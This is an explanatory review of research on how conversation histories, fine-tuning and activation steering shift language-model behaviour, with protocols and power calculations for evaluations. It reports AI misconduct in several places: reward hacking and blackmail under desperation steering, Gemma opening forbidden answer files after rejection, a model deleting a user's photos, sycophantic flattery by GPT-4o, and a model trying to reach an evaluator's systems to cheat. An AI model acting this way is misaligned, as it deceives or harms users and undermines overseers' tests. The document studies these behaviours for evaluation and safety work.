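|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

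Capability changed by at most 1.7 points in six of the eight models, but four of those six shifted toward misalignment by about 0.2 or more. Loss of capability is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for the misalignment in these four. It may explain part of the shift in Ministral, which became the most misaligned and lost the most capability.

Qwen3 8B's capability score rose slightly, but the share of its open-ended replies that were coherent fell by 26.5 points (last column). The benchmarks therefore missed a decline in the quality of its writing as well as a change in its disposition. The drop also makes the misalignment figures less certain, because Domingues and colleagues scored only coherent replies, which may not have been typical of the model.

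Qwen3.8 27B hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues suggest that its design may explain this, because their training method altered the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. Gemma 4 31B also changed little overall, although its shift for deception was 0.425. Model size had no clear relationship with the average shift, and the two newest models changed least. Betley and colleagues, by contrast, found higher rates in more capable models. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

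A short test of behaviour can miss a change too. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's original eight questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Scores on the eight questions tracked the overall amount of misalignment well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but were much worse at showing which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of trained models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

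### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change of this kind also reached the public on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

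In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to the company's emphasis on short-term feedback from users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) added that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It described this as an early assessment, and neither account included an experiment that isolated the cause.

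Before the release, OpenAI had run its usual tests of mathematics, programming, conversation and personality, and the results "generally looked good". It had also run an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of people, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it. The testers' impressions were therefore the only reason OpenAI had to hold back the update. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

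The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem. Sycophantic replies tend to please people, so users' approval could rise because the model had become more sycophantic. The thumbs-up reward had the same weakness, so training and the A/B test could both favour sycophancy. Expert testers who judged the replies by other standards had a better chance of noticing it.

OpenAI published no scores, so we can't tell from this case whether capability stayed within a particular bound. But the case shows that a developer with benchmarks, user trials and expert testers can still release a model whose behaviour it has to reverse within days.

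After the reversal, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates before release, and announce even small changes to its models. Problems with personality, reliability or deception could now block a release, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions.

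## Whether the shifts come from one underlying state

A sad message lowered the accuracy of some warmth-trained models, and repeated rejection made Gemma break more rules. The weights stayed the same in both cases, but that doesn't establish that the model was in a state that would also affect other tasks. It might instead have been playing a role. After several despairing replies, a model may keep writing as a despairing character would, because such text usually continues that way. Or it might respond to each cue separately. Rejection gives it a reason to look up the answer and a deadline gives it a reason to skip a test, but the two responses may not share a cause.

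| Explanation | What should shift | What should weaken the shift |
|---|---|---|
| A shared state | Many behaviours, including some unrelated to the cause | Reducing the internal representation, even if the text stays the same |
| Role-play | Whatever suits the character or tone of the text so far | Rewriting the earlier text in another tone, or ending the scene |
| Separate cues | Only behaviours for which the text supplies a reason | Removing that piece of information, whatever the tone |

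A model can be playing a role and still have one underlying state that shifts its choices. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI assistant to a character in a novel that the language model is writing. A representation of desperation helps the model predict what a desperate character will do next, and that representation could then affect several of the character's decisions. Role-play can also have real consequences, such as when an agent deletes a file while in character.

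### Emotion representations without a stored mood

Sofroniew and colleagues built directions for 171 emotion words from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about each emotion. They then had the model choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and rated each activity with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain means the model would choose an activity about 77% of the time if it had chosen it half the time before.

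Jhaveri and colleagues also cite results from the same study in which steering towards desperation raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72% and the rate of reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) from 5% to 70%. A shared state should affect behaviours as different as these, although ordinary text may never push a model as far as steering did.

Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent activity that represented the Assistant's mood. The model's emotion representations mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the current passage and the upcoming words. Readings taken just before a reply correlated at 0.87 with readings during the reply, while readings at the end of the user's message correlated with them at 0.59.

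Earlier emotion can still affect later text. In one prompt, a user says their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. In the model's later layers, a small difference between the versions persisted through the description of the party. The difference grew just before the reply, where the "happy" reading was much higher in the "really good" version.

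A mechanism called attention makes this possible. At each token t, an attention head combines information stored at that token and all earlier ones:

oₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ, summed over i ≤ t

Here vᵢ is the information stored at token i, and aₜᵢ is the weight it receives at token t. The weights add up to 1. Suppose a frustrated reply left a trace in its stored information. If the user then asks about refrigerators, the weights on that reply may be so small that the trace has almost no effect, but they may rise again and restore the effect when the user returns to the original puzzle. The reply can therefore have a lasting influence without a mood that stays active throughout the conversation.

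A calm reply is weak evidence that an effect has ended. After Jhaveri and colleagues asked Gemma the refrigerator question, its tone recovered, but the negative feeling it reported stayed elevated. Gemma may simply have based its report on the transcript, but that would also be a lasting effect of the earlier text.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that Claude's emotion representations are only partly comparable to emotions in animals. An animal's emotion reorganises its attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas these representations influence Claude's output without such a reorganisation. If this is right, the effects of fear on people are a poor guide to how many of a model's behaviours a "fear" direction will affect.

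### Hidden valence and later choices

Berg and Kaiser's experiments on choices between two fictional zones are evidence that more than the wording matters. Changing the stored computations for one zone shifted the odds of the later choice even when every word stayed the same. In one conversation with OLMo-2-32B, the log-odds in favour of the steered zone rose from 1.78 to 3.53. The model chose that zone both times, so a record of its choices alone would not have shown the shift.

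Berg and Kaiser asked the models to repeat, word for word, a passage about a zone. In four of the five models with a robust effect, accuracy stayed broadly stable as the steering got stronger. In the fifth, Mistral Small, recall got worse at high strengths. The results for the other four are close to a dissociation, in which steering changes a free choice but not performance on a task with a right answer, although Berg and Kaiser state no bound on the loss of recall.

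The results for Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B, the two models without a robust effect, are harder to interpret. Berg and Kaiser also asked which zone the models would rather avoid. When they combined the answers to both questions, the valence direction had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions in all seven models. But in Qwen3-32B the effect came entirely from the question about avoidance, and in Gemma it shrank at the highest steering strengths. Gemma also tended to reject a steered zone whether the steering was positive or negative. An evaluator who had asked only one question could have missed an effect in Qwen, or mistaken Gemma's tendency to reject steered zones for a response to valence.

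To test whether the model was acting on a state of its own, Berg and Kaiser ran another version of the experiment in which a person called Maya made the visits. They steered the model only while it processed the passages about her visits. In the three models they tested, this shifted the model's own choice 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 times as much as steering during its own visits did. The steering also changed the models' predictions for Sam, who had never been to either zone, at least as much as it changed their own preferences. The valence seems to have become attached to the place, so that the models predicted anyone would act on it.

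The design can show that valence leaves a hidden trace, but it can't detect a mood that affects everything equally. A general bad mood, for example, would presumably make both zones look worse, so it wouldn't create a preference between them.

Berg and Kaiser also gave OLMo a tool that removed the steering, without telling it what the steering did. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 4–5% under positive steering and about 7% under random steering. The steering also changed what OLMo wrote, so the model may have been responding to the negative tone of its own replies. In one conversation, the model removed the steering in the same turn in which it denied having personal experiences, so its words would have been a poor guide to its behavior.

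### What a model's self-report can and can't show

Asking a model how it feels is the easiest way to check whether an induction worked. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such answers with internal probes in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations. After every turn, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, then removed the question and answer before the conversation continued.

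Jhaveri and colleagues cite an earlier version of the paper for the finding that self-reports track probes in some models, though only weakly in Gemma 3. The revised version shows that the result depends heavily on when the probe is read. Readings taken before the question were positively and significantly associated with the self-reported ratings in 13 of the 32 combinations of model and feeling, and explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings in those 13. Readings taken after the question, just before the model answered, had such an association in 19 combinations and explained 13.6% of the variation in those.

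The question about feelings typically moved the probe readings by 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message. A question about the length of the previous reply moved them just as much, so mentioning feelings did not cause the shift. This fits Sofroniew and colleagues' finding that emotion representations follow the current passage. Information from before the question may still be available through attention, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that the models used it for their ratings.

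Steering along the probe direction changed the ratings as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, so they weren't arbitrary. But they were unspecific, since a rating was most strongly associated with the probe for the feeling being rated in only 9 combinations. The models' ratings of themselves were also almost as closely related to their ratings of the user as to their ratings of the assistant in the third person. Larger models did no better at tracking the state that preceded the question, although this is weak evidence about models much larger than 27 billion parameters. The researchers used only one wording and didn't let the models reason before they answered.

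A model can also fail to report a state that strongly affects its behaviour. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added the pain direction from the button experiments to three models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 steered trials. Yet when steered with the same direction, it chose in 80% to 83% of trials to delete a user's photos instead of turning on a lamp, compared with 16% to 29% under the sadness direction.

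When the models answered, a probe could still tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. After brief extra training on other tasks, the models correctly named the injected direction on every test task, even though the visible text was identical in all conditions. The steering had therefore not worn off, and the models' earlier silence was a failure to report it.

Keeping the steering on during the question made little difference. At about the strength used in the button experiments, the models named pain at most 1.9% of the time. At a higher strength, Llama 3.1 8B named it in 37.8% of its self-reports, but also in 38.3% of its judgements of a neutral passage written by someone else. Without that comparison, the 37.8% would have looked like successful introspection. The models did sometimes report sadness and fear. In 6 of 20 comparisons, they named the injected emotion more often for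 themselves than for the neutral passage.

A questionnaire alone can mislead an evaluator in either direction. A model may deny a change that affects its choices, or describe itself as anxious because the preceding text is about anxiety. An evaluator who relied on the answers would discard some inductions that worked and keep some that had changed only the model's self-description. A probe reading taken before the question is asked and a choice on an unrelated task would each provide evidence that doesn't depend on that self-description.

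### Can agreement between measures be trusted?

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) points out that a single measure of a model's welfare is easy to dismiss because it may be invalid, so it tests whether independent measures agree. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) notes that such comparisons can also show that what a model reports differs from what it chooses.

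Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that agreement among a model's self-reports, choices and internal readings would be strong evidence of one underlying state. A developer can train a model so that all three change together, whereas a person pretending to be in pain can't easily change their hormones and brain activity to match. They cite an experiment in which training on about 600 questions and answers that asserted consciousness shifted 20 preferences the training had never mentioned. The indicators may therefore agree because of the training they share, rather than because of a state that exists independently of it.

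Xiao and colleagues also argue that nothing in the world exposes a bad measure of AI welfare. When Michigan used an algorithm to detect benefit fraud, it wrongly accused more than 34,000 people, and a lawsuit eventually forced changes. A wrong welfare score harms nobody so visibly. Xiao and colleagues call AI welfare "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of indifference to the truth. They take no position on whether AI systems could have morally relevant inner states, but they oppose using welfare scores to decide whether a company may release a model.

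Jhaveri and colleagues reply with a more modest concept, "functional welfare", by which they mean welfare-like behaviours and dispositions that vary with how well the model represents itself as doing relative to its goals. On this account, a state exists only if it helps explain behaviour, and a state that predicts rule-breaking can be checked against whether the model breaks rules. They conclude that if training removes only the expressions of distress, there was no robust state to begin with, whereas training that changes all the related dispositions has changed the state.

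This answers the complaint about external checks by giving up the claim that the measures reveal welfare in the moral sense. Xiao and colleagues can still say that any such state is a product of design, but that makes little difference to a safety evaluator. An agent that opens a forbidden file has caused an observable problem whether or not its developer could have trained it otherwise, and Xiao and colleagues themselves want restrictions on AI to rest on observable harms.

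### Three tests of a functional state

Jhaveri and colleagues propose three tests and apply them to Gemma 3 27B.

Jhaveri and colleagues' indicators all moved towards distress, but the situation with the largest effect differed between them. The frustration probe and the judge's ratings of Gemma's replies rose most over the control conversations when a user rejected Gemma's answers to ordinary requests. Self-reported negative feeling rose most when another model dismissed Gemma's work and kept changing the requirements, and the desperation probe rose most in conversations with a user in crisis. On the impossible puzzles, the judge's frustration ratings were high, but the probe didn't change significantly. Jhaveri and colleagues interpret this as a family of related states. With only 12 test scenarios per situation, some of the disagreement may also be noise.

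The evidence only partly supports the claim that the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. The probes, trained on separate stories about setbacks, predicted rule-breaking, but the rule-breaking still followed rejection, so the setting was not very different. Rejection had no effect on correcting arithmetic, and weak steering did not reproduce the rule-breaking.

Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that models still differ when they continue the same conversation. They retrained Gemma in five ways and gave every version the same transcripts, in which the original model had received seven rejections. They needed shared transcripts because a retrained model normally writes calmer replies, and having those replies in its context could account for its better behaviour later on.

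Three versions were trained on Gemma's own correct arithmetic solutions, rewritten with calm or neutral commentary. Two of these were also trained to review work for planted errors. Another version was trained to play a joyful character, and the last was trained on invented documents that present failure as a normal part of long projects. The original model misbehaved 64.7% of the time after the rejections, and all changes in the table are relative to the original model. The "extra misbehaviour" column shows the difference in misbehaviour between rejection and neutral histories, calculated from the published figures.

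| Version | Change in frustration probe | Change in misbehaviour after rejection | Extra misbehaviour due to rejection | Change in arithmetic steps repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 15.5 points | – |
| Calm commentary and review | −0.42 SD | −18.5 points | 11.7 points | +3.3 to +5.5 points |
| Neutral commentary and review | −0.31 SD | −16.3 points | 17.5 points | About the same |
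| Calm commentary only | −0.32 SD | −11.7 points | 18.1 points | −2.0 to −3.2 points |
| Joyful character | −0.66 SD | −29.2 points | 3.0 points | −5.2 points |
| Documents about failure | −1.07 SD | −39.1 points | −3.2 points | −22.7 points |

Every version misbehaved less on identical text, so the reduction can't be due to calmer earlier replies. For the version with neutral commentary and review, the 95% interval for the reduction is 12.5 to 20.4 points.

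The three versions trained on arithmetic solutions behaved better after both rejection and neutral conversations, but rejection still added between 12 and 18 points to their misbehaviour, so most of the state-dependent shift remained. Only the joyful character and the documents about failure clearly reduced that shift, and both made Gemma worse at repairing errors.

Passing this test also doesn't show that one state caused the misbehaviour. The test compares models with different weights, and training could have changed the probe reading and the rule-breaking separately, or made the models less inclined to continue in the role of a frustrated assistant. The result rules out a change in tone alone, but it leaves all three explanations of the original shift open.

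### How much an evaluator has to settle

An evaluator can act on a repeatable shift without knowing which explanation is right. If rejection makes a coding agent open forbidden files, its developer has a reason to restrict access or change the training, whether the agent is in an underlying state, playing a role, or looking for information it lacks.

Which explanation is right affects what else we should expect the agent to do. If a shared state is responsible, a rise in one kind of misbehaviour suggests that others will rise too, and a probe might reveal the risk before the agent misbehaves. If the agent is playing a role, the risk should depend on the tone of its transcript, and a neutral summary of its failed attempts might be safer than the full record. If it responds to separate cues, a summary with the same information wouldn't help, and results for rejection would be little help in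 predicting its response to deadlines or threats.

So far, the evidence for a state with broad effects comes mainly from steering. In ordinary conversations, rejection raised several measures of distress in Gemma, but almost all the extra misbehaviour was of one kind. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model will lie more because it opens the answer key after repeated failure, or that it is safe in other ways because it leaves the key alone.

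## How to build an evaluation that detects such shifts

A change in one kind of choice is a poor predictor of changes in others, so an evaluation has to measure several kinds of choice in more than one state. The protocol below gives a model a conversation history, saves that history, and starts every test from a fresh copy of it.

1. Write conversations that should induce each state, plus neutral ones with the same tasks and length.
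2. Check the inductions with more than one measure.
3. Save each conversation at the point where testing begins.
4. Ask closed-form questions, each from its own copy of the saved conversation.
5. Set open-ended and agentic tasks from further copies.
6. Compare the results with those after the neutral conversations, using limits and sample sizes chosen before the first run.

Jhaveri and colleagues followed much of this plan with Gemma. They argue that evaluators who test only fresh copies of a model may miss faults that appear in low states, such as cheating and giving up, and in high states, such as sycophancy and excessive compliance.

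### Inductions and neutral histories

The states should come from events that happen in ordinary use.

| State | What happens before the test | Neutral comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The user rejects seven answers in a row | The same requests, each followed by "Okay" |
| Success | The user confirms that seven answers are right | The same |
| Hostility | The user insults the model without judging its answers | The same |
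| Praise | The user compliments the model without judging its answers | The same |
| Long neutral work | The model completes 100 routine requests | The last seven of those requests |

An insulting rejection combines harsh treatment with the information that the model's answer was wrong, so the table separates the two. A further condition can include both to test whether their effects are additive.

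The evaluator also needs a condition with no history, because Weerasekara and colleagues found that even a neutral message can change the results. In Llama 3.1 8B, a biased message raised the measured bias by 0.051 compared with no message but lowered it by 0.035 compared with a neutral one. Without the neutral condition, the biased content would have appeared to raise the measured bias rather than lower it.

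A model may write longer replies after a rejection, so conversations with the same number of turns can still differ in length. The evaluator can correct for this by letting the model write freely, counting the tokens, and lengthening the neutral conversations where necessary. This is better than replacing the model's replies with shorter ones, because the model's own words can help sustain the state, as they did in Gemma.

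Each state needs dozens of different conversations, so that the result doesn't depend on one script. Weerasekara and colleagues used a panel of three models to check the messages they had generated. Each message had to sound natural and express the intended bias clearly, and its rating for that bias had to be at least 1.5 points out of 5 higher than for any other. The panel also had to identify the bias without seeing its label. The researchers rewrote failed messages up to three times. The same procedure could check that a hostile message conveys hostility and not, for example, urgency.

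### Checking the induction

A change in tone or a model's self-report is weak evidence on its own that an induction worked. Jhaveri and colleagues used both, along with internal probes. They asked for the self-report in a separate copy of the conversation, which they used for nothing else, so that the questions about feelings could not affect later behaviour. If the model isn't open-weight, an evaluator can replace the probes with a choice on an unrelated task, provided that this choice isn't also one of the main outcomes.

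Even a few conversations can be enough for this check. Jhaveri and colleagues compared frustration after rejection with frustration in the matching control for 12 scenarios. If rejection made no difference, frustration would be equally likely to be higher or lower in each scenario, and the chance of all 12 differing in the same direction would be 2 in 4,096. On ordinary requests, frustration was higher after rejection in all 12 scenarios, which gives p ≈ 0.0005, or 0.002 after correction for testing four settings.

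The main analysis should include every conversation, even those where the induction seems to have failed. Dropping conversations where the model stayed calm would leave only the scenarios that most easily upset it, and the neutral group would no longer be comparable.

The state also has to last until the test. Gemma's frustrated tone almost vanished after one unrelated question, so the first test item should directly follow the induction. Agentic tasks can take many steps, so the evaluator can read the probe again at the end. Adding a few neutral turns before the test in some runs would show how quickly the effect fades.

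### Closed-form questions from the saved context

The evaluator must ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation, because earlier answers can influence later ones, as AMEL showed for verdicts. When testing agents, the evaluator must also restore the files and tools to their original condition.

The closed-form battery needs three kinds of question. Standard benchmark questions show whether the state damages ordinary performance. Comprehension questions check whether the model still understands the choices in the other battery, for instance by asking which of two buttons deletes the user's photos. The third kind is questions the model gets right only some of the time. Including them is the best way to answer the objection about ceiling effects.

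To find questions of the third kind, the evaluator can ask each candidate question 20 times after neutral histories and keep those that the model answers correctly 30% to 70% of the time. Some questions will fall in that range by chance, so the evaluator should measure the neutral rate again with new answers before comparing it with the induced rate. Otherwise, a return to the questions' usual rates could look like an effect of the state.

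Both batteries should use the same temperature and format wherever possible. If the model writes its reasoning before making a choice, it should also do so before answering factual questions.

### Open-ended and agentic tasks

The second battery should contain tasks in which a sensible model might respond in more than one way.

| Task | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | How likely is a software project to finish late? | The probability the model gives |
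| Ambiguous case | Is a colleague's short message a complaint? | How often it says yes |
| Free task choice | Should it next fix a hard bug or tidy the documentation? | How often it picks the bug |
| Advice | Should someone leave a secure job to start a business? | The recommendation, separately from the tone |
| Effort | Review a long contract, with no required length | Pages opened and planted errors found |
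| Chance to cut corners | Repair a program while the expected outputs are in a forbidden file | Whether it opens the file |

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test of optimism that is useful for the risk estimates. The test asks a model how likely a good or bad situation is, once for an abstract person and once for itself, with answers on an 11-point percentage scale. An evaluator could ask the same questions after every history. Using both good and bad events helps distinguish pessimism, which should raise estimates for bad events and lower them for good ones, from a general tendency to give larger numbers, which would raise both.

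Free task choice already has some experimental support. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes work by Gilg and colleagues, who asked models to choose between pairs of tasks and found an internal direction that tracked the models' preferences. Steering along this direction made Gemma 3 27B choose tasks it would otherwise have rejected, but did not do so in a larger Qwen model. An evaluator should swap the order of the two tasks in half the runs, since some models favour whichever option comes first.

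To measure effort, an evaluation needs two versions of the same task, one with no special instructions and one that asks the model to do its best. These versions measure typical and maximum performance, respectively. If a history of failure makes the model find fewer errors in the first version but not the second, the model can still do the work but tends to do less of it.

The chance to cut corners should come in a new task, so that the earlier rejections give the model no practical reason to look up the answer.

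Such tests also need secure isolation. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, once gave a model a cybersecurity task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model persistently tried to cheat, even running code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. It did no damage but set off a security alert.

### A judgement-bias task

The ambiguous cases resemble those in a test of mood for animals, which can't describe their moods. In 2004, Harding, Paul and Mendl trained rats to press a lever at one tone to get food, and to leave it alone at another to avoid a burst of white noise. They then moved some of the rats to unpredictable housing, where the bedding might be damp or a strange rat might appear. Finally, they played the rats tones between the two.

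The rats in unpredictable housing were slower to press the lever at the food tone and at the ambiguous tones close to it, as if they expected food less. They also tended to press less often, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. Their accuracy on the trained tones didn't differ detectably from that of the other rats. However, the test statistics imply that the study had only nine rats, too few to rule out a considerable loss of accuracy, so the apparent dissociation is uncertain.

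*Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals* (Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues, 2020) combined 71 studies that used this method across 22 species. Animals in better conditions judged ambiguous signals more optimistically. The average effect was small across all signals and larger when the analysis excluded the signals the animals had learned, as expected under the margin account.

A later experiment shows why the induction needs its own check. In *Housing conditions affect rat responses to two types of ambiguity*, Parker, Paul and colleagues (2014) found that rats in ordinary housing made more pessimistic choices than rats in unpredictable housing, and also behaved more anxiously in two other tests. The judgement task may therefore have worked correctly, and the unpredictable housing may not have worsened the rats' mood as the researchers expected. Without the other tests, the result would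 have looked like a failure of the task.

A version for language models could use short messages instead of tones. The evaluator would collect ambiguous messages, such as "Can we talk about your report tomorrow?", that the model reads as good news about half the time after a neutral history. Clearly good and clearly bad messages would replace the trained tones. If a state lowers the log-odds of a good-news reading by 0.5 for every message, the share of ambiguous messages that the model reads as good news falls from 50% to 38%. For clearly good messages that start at log-odds of 4, the share falls only from 98.2% to 97.1%.

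Williams proposed a similar test in October 2026 but hasn't run it, and none of the three main studies Williams reviewed looked for this kind of bias. The test would apply activation steering at increasing strengths and compare the resulting answers with unsteered ones. An evaluation of ordinary use could replace the steering with conversation histories.

A positive result would still have more than one explanation. Williams points out that human writing describes how bad moods make people pessimistic, so a model might be playing a character in a bad mood. The predictions should also be specific to each state, because if a model resembles people, fear should make its interpretations more pessimistic, but anger might make them more optimistic.

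### When the results show a dissociation

A dissociation requires that the confidence interval for the change in choices exclude zero and that the interval for the change in capability lie entirely within limits chosen in advance. The second requirement is called an *equivalence test* and conventionally uses a 90% interval, which allows a 5% chance of error at each end.

A non-significant change in accuracy doesn't show that accuracy stayed the same. Suppose a model's score on 200 questions falls from 90% to 88%, because six answers change from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. The fall isn't statistically significant, but the 90% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 0.3. The result is compatible with both no loss and a loss that a developer would want to know about.

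The limit on accuracy loss should be the smallest loss that would matter in practice, and it should be small in log-odds compared with the change in choices. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 89% is a change of 0.11 in log-odds, while a rise in a forbidden act from 2% to 5% is a change of 0.95. If every factual question started at 90% accuracy and the log-odds of a right answer fell by 0.95, accuracy would fall to about 78%.

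Real questions don't all start at 90%, so questions whose answers vary provide a fairer comparison. The evaluator can estimate the shift in log-odds on these questions and on choices with similar starting rates, then calculate an interval for the difference between the two shifts. One shift can be significant and the other not even when the two estimates are almost the same, so that result alone doesn't show that the shifts differ.

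The average can also hide opposite changes on different questions. To detect them, the evaluator should record how often individual answers change and compare this with how often they change between two neutral runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) makes this kind of comparison in a null test, where both samples come from the same model and any difference must be noise. Kaplan's instrument, which it adapts, also included positive controls, or changes already known to have an effect. An evaluator who finds no shift needs such a control to show that the test could have detected one.

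### How many runs it takes

Power is the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size. At the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, the number of independent runs needed in each condition to detect a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 2% to 5%, the bracket is 0.0671 and the squared difference is 0.0009, so n is about 590. Studying a choice that starts at 50% takes far fewer runs. An increase of 1 in log-odds raises that rate to 73%, which about 70 runs per condition can detect. Starting from 2%, the same increase raises the rate only to 5.3%, and detecting it takes about 510 runs per condition.

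Showing that accuracy is stable takes many more observations. With different questions in each condition, the number needed to keep the change within a limit L is

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / L²

if the true change is zero. For 90% accuracy and a limit of one point, this gives about 15,400 questions per condition, more than the whole MMLU test set.

Using the same questions in both conditions replaces 2p(1 − p) with c, the share of questions the model gets right in one condition and wrong in the other. The evaluator needs about 3,400 questions if c is 4% and about 8,600 if it is 10%. Because the number depends on c, it's worth running the neutral condition twice beforehand to see how many results change by chance.

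| Aim | Needed per condition |
|---|---|
| Detect a choice rising from 50% to 73% | 70 runs |
| Detect a choice rising from 2% to 5% | 590 runs |
| Show that 90% accuracy is stable within 1 point, using different questions | 15,400 questions |
| The same, using paired questions of which 4% change | 3,400 questions |
| The same paired comparison, within 2 points | 860 questions |
| Show that a factual success rate near 50% shifts by less than 0.25 in log-odds | 1,100 attempts |

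If 4% of results change, the tightest limit an evaluator can meet with 80% power is about 1.6 points on GSM8K's test set of about 1,300 problems, and about 4 points on a set of 200 questions.

*evalci* (2026) presents a software library that calculates statistical power for comparisons between models. It can also simulate cases in which the same questions are hard for both models. The simple formula for independent samples doesn't account for this overlap.

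### Repeated runs and related scenarios

Running each scenario several times gives a better estimate of what the model does in that scenario, but it doesn't make the scenarios more varied. If there are n scenarios with k pairs of runs each, a pair being one induced and one neutral run, the standard error of the average change is

√[(B + W/k) / n]

where B is how much the true change varies between scenarios and W is how much the result varies between pairs in the same scenario. Take 50 scenarios with B = 0.04 and W = 0.4. One pair per scenario gives a standard error of 9.4 percentage points, ten give 4.0 and a hundred give 3.0. No number of extra runs could bring it below 2.8, so after the first ten it is better to write new scenarios.

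An analysis that treats every run as independent will therefore be too confident. Temkit had 8,387 bias scores but only 63 test items. Scores for the same item had a correlation of 0.066, which sounds negligible. With about 133 scores per item, however, the usual correction divides the sample by

1 + (133 − 1) × 0.066 ≈ 9.7

and leaves the equivalent of about 870 independent scores. Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

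A simple remedy is to resample whole scenarios. The evaluator draws scenarios at random with replacement, keeps all the runs from each, recalculates the change and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval. Different wordings of one question are also resampled as a group.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends reducing noise by sampling several answers to each question and by using next-token probabilities where the developer makes them available. It advises against changing the temperature for this purpose. In a test of dispositions, a lower temperature would also hide some of the variation that the evaluator wants to measure.

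### Many outcomes

Five states and six kinds of task give 30 comparisons. If no state had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result significant at the 0.05 level would be 79%. Holm's method corrects for this by testing the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/30, the next below 0.05/29, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. *evalci* offers both and applies them to every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer not to report.

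With correction for multiple comparisons, detecting a rise from 2% to 5% at the strictest of the 30 thresholds takes about 1,200 runs per condition instead of 590. It's therefore sensible to name one main outcome for each state in advance, such as corner-cutting after failure or agreement with false claims after praise, and to treat the rest as exploratory.

### Errors by model judges

A program can check whether an agent opened a file, but deciding whether advice was cautious or a review was thorough takes judgment. Evaluators often use another model to judge such qualities, and its errors can look like a shift in the model being tested. *BiasScope* (2026) lists features that can sway model judges even when they add nothing of value, including neat formatting, unnecessary explanations and a false appearance of precision. If failure makes a model write longer explanations, a judge might give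 it a higher score for effort even if it did no more work.

Suppose a judge wrongly reports corner-cutting in 1% of calm replies and 4% of frustrated ones. The evaluation would then show a three-point rise even if no model had cut a corner. That is as large as the rise from 2% to 5% that took 590 runs to detect. The judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, so people need to check a sample of its decisions separately for each condition.

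If the judge makes the same errors in both conditions, the evaluator can correct the rates:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a judge flags corner-cutting in 5% of runs, and it catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the other runs, the estimated true rate is about 3.8%. The judge's error rates are also estimates, so their uncertainty should widen the final interval.

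AISI followed a similar procedure with an automated cheating detector. It revised the detector several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had identified. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the detector may still miss cases.

The judge should see one reply at a time, without the earlier conversation or any sign of which condition the reply came from. To test whether tone affects the judge's scores for substance, the evaluator can add an apology to some replies, remove one from others, and check whether those scores change.

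### Inductions that suggest the answer

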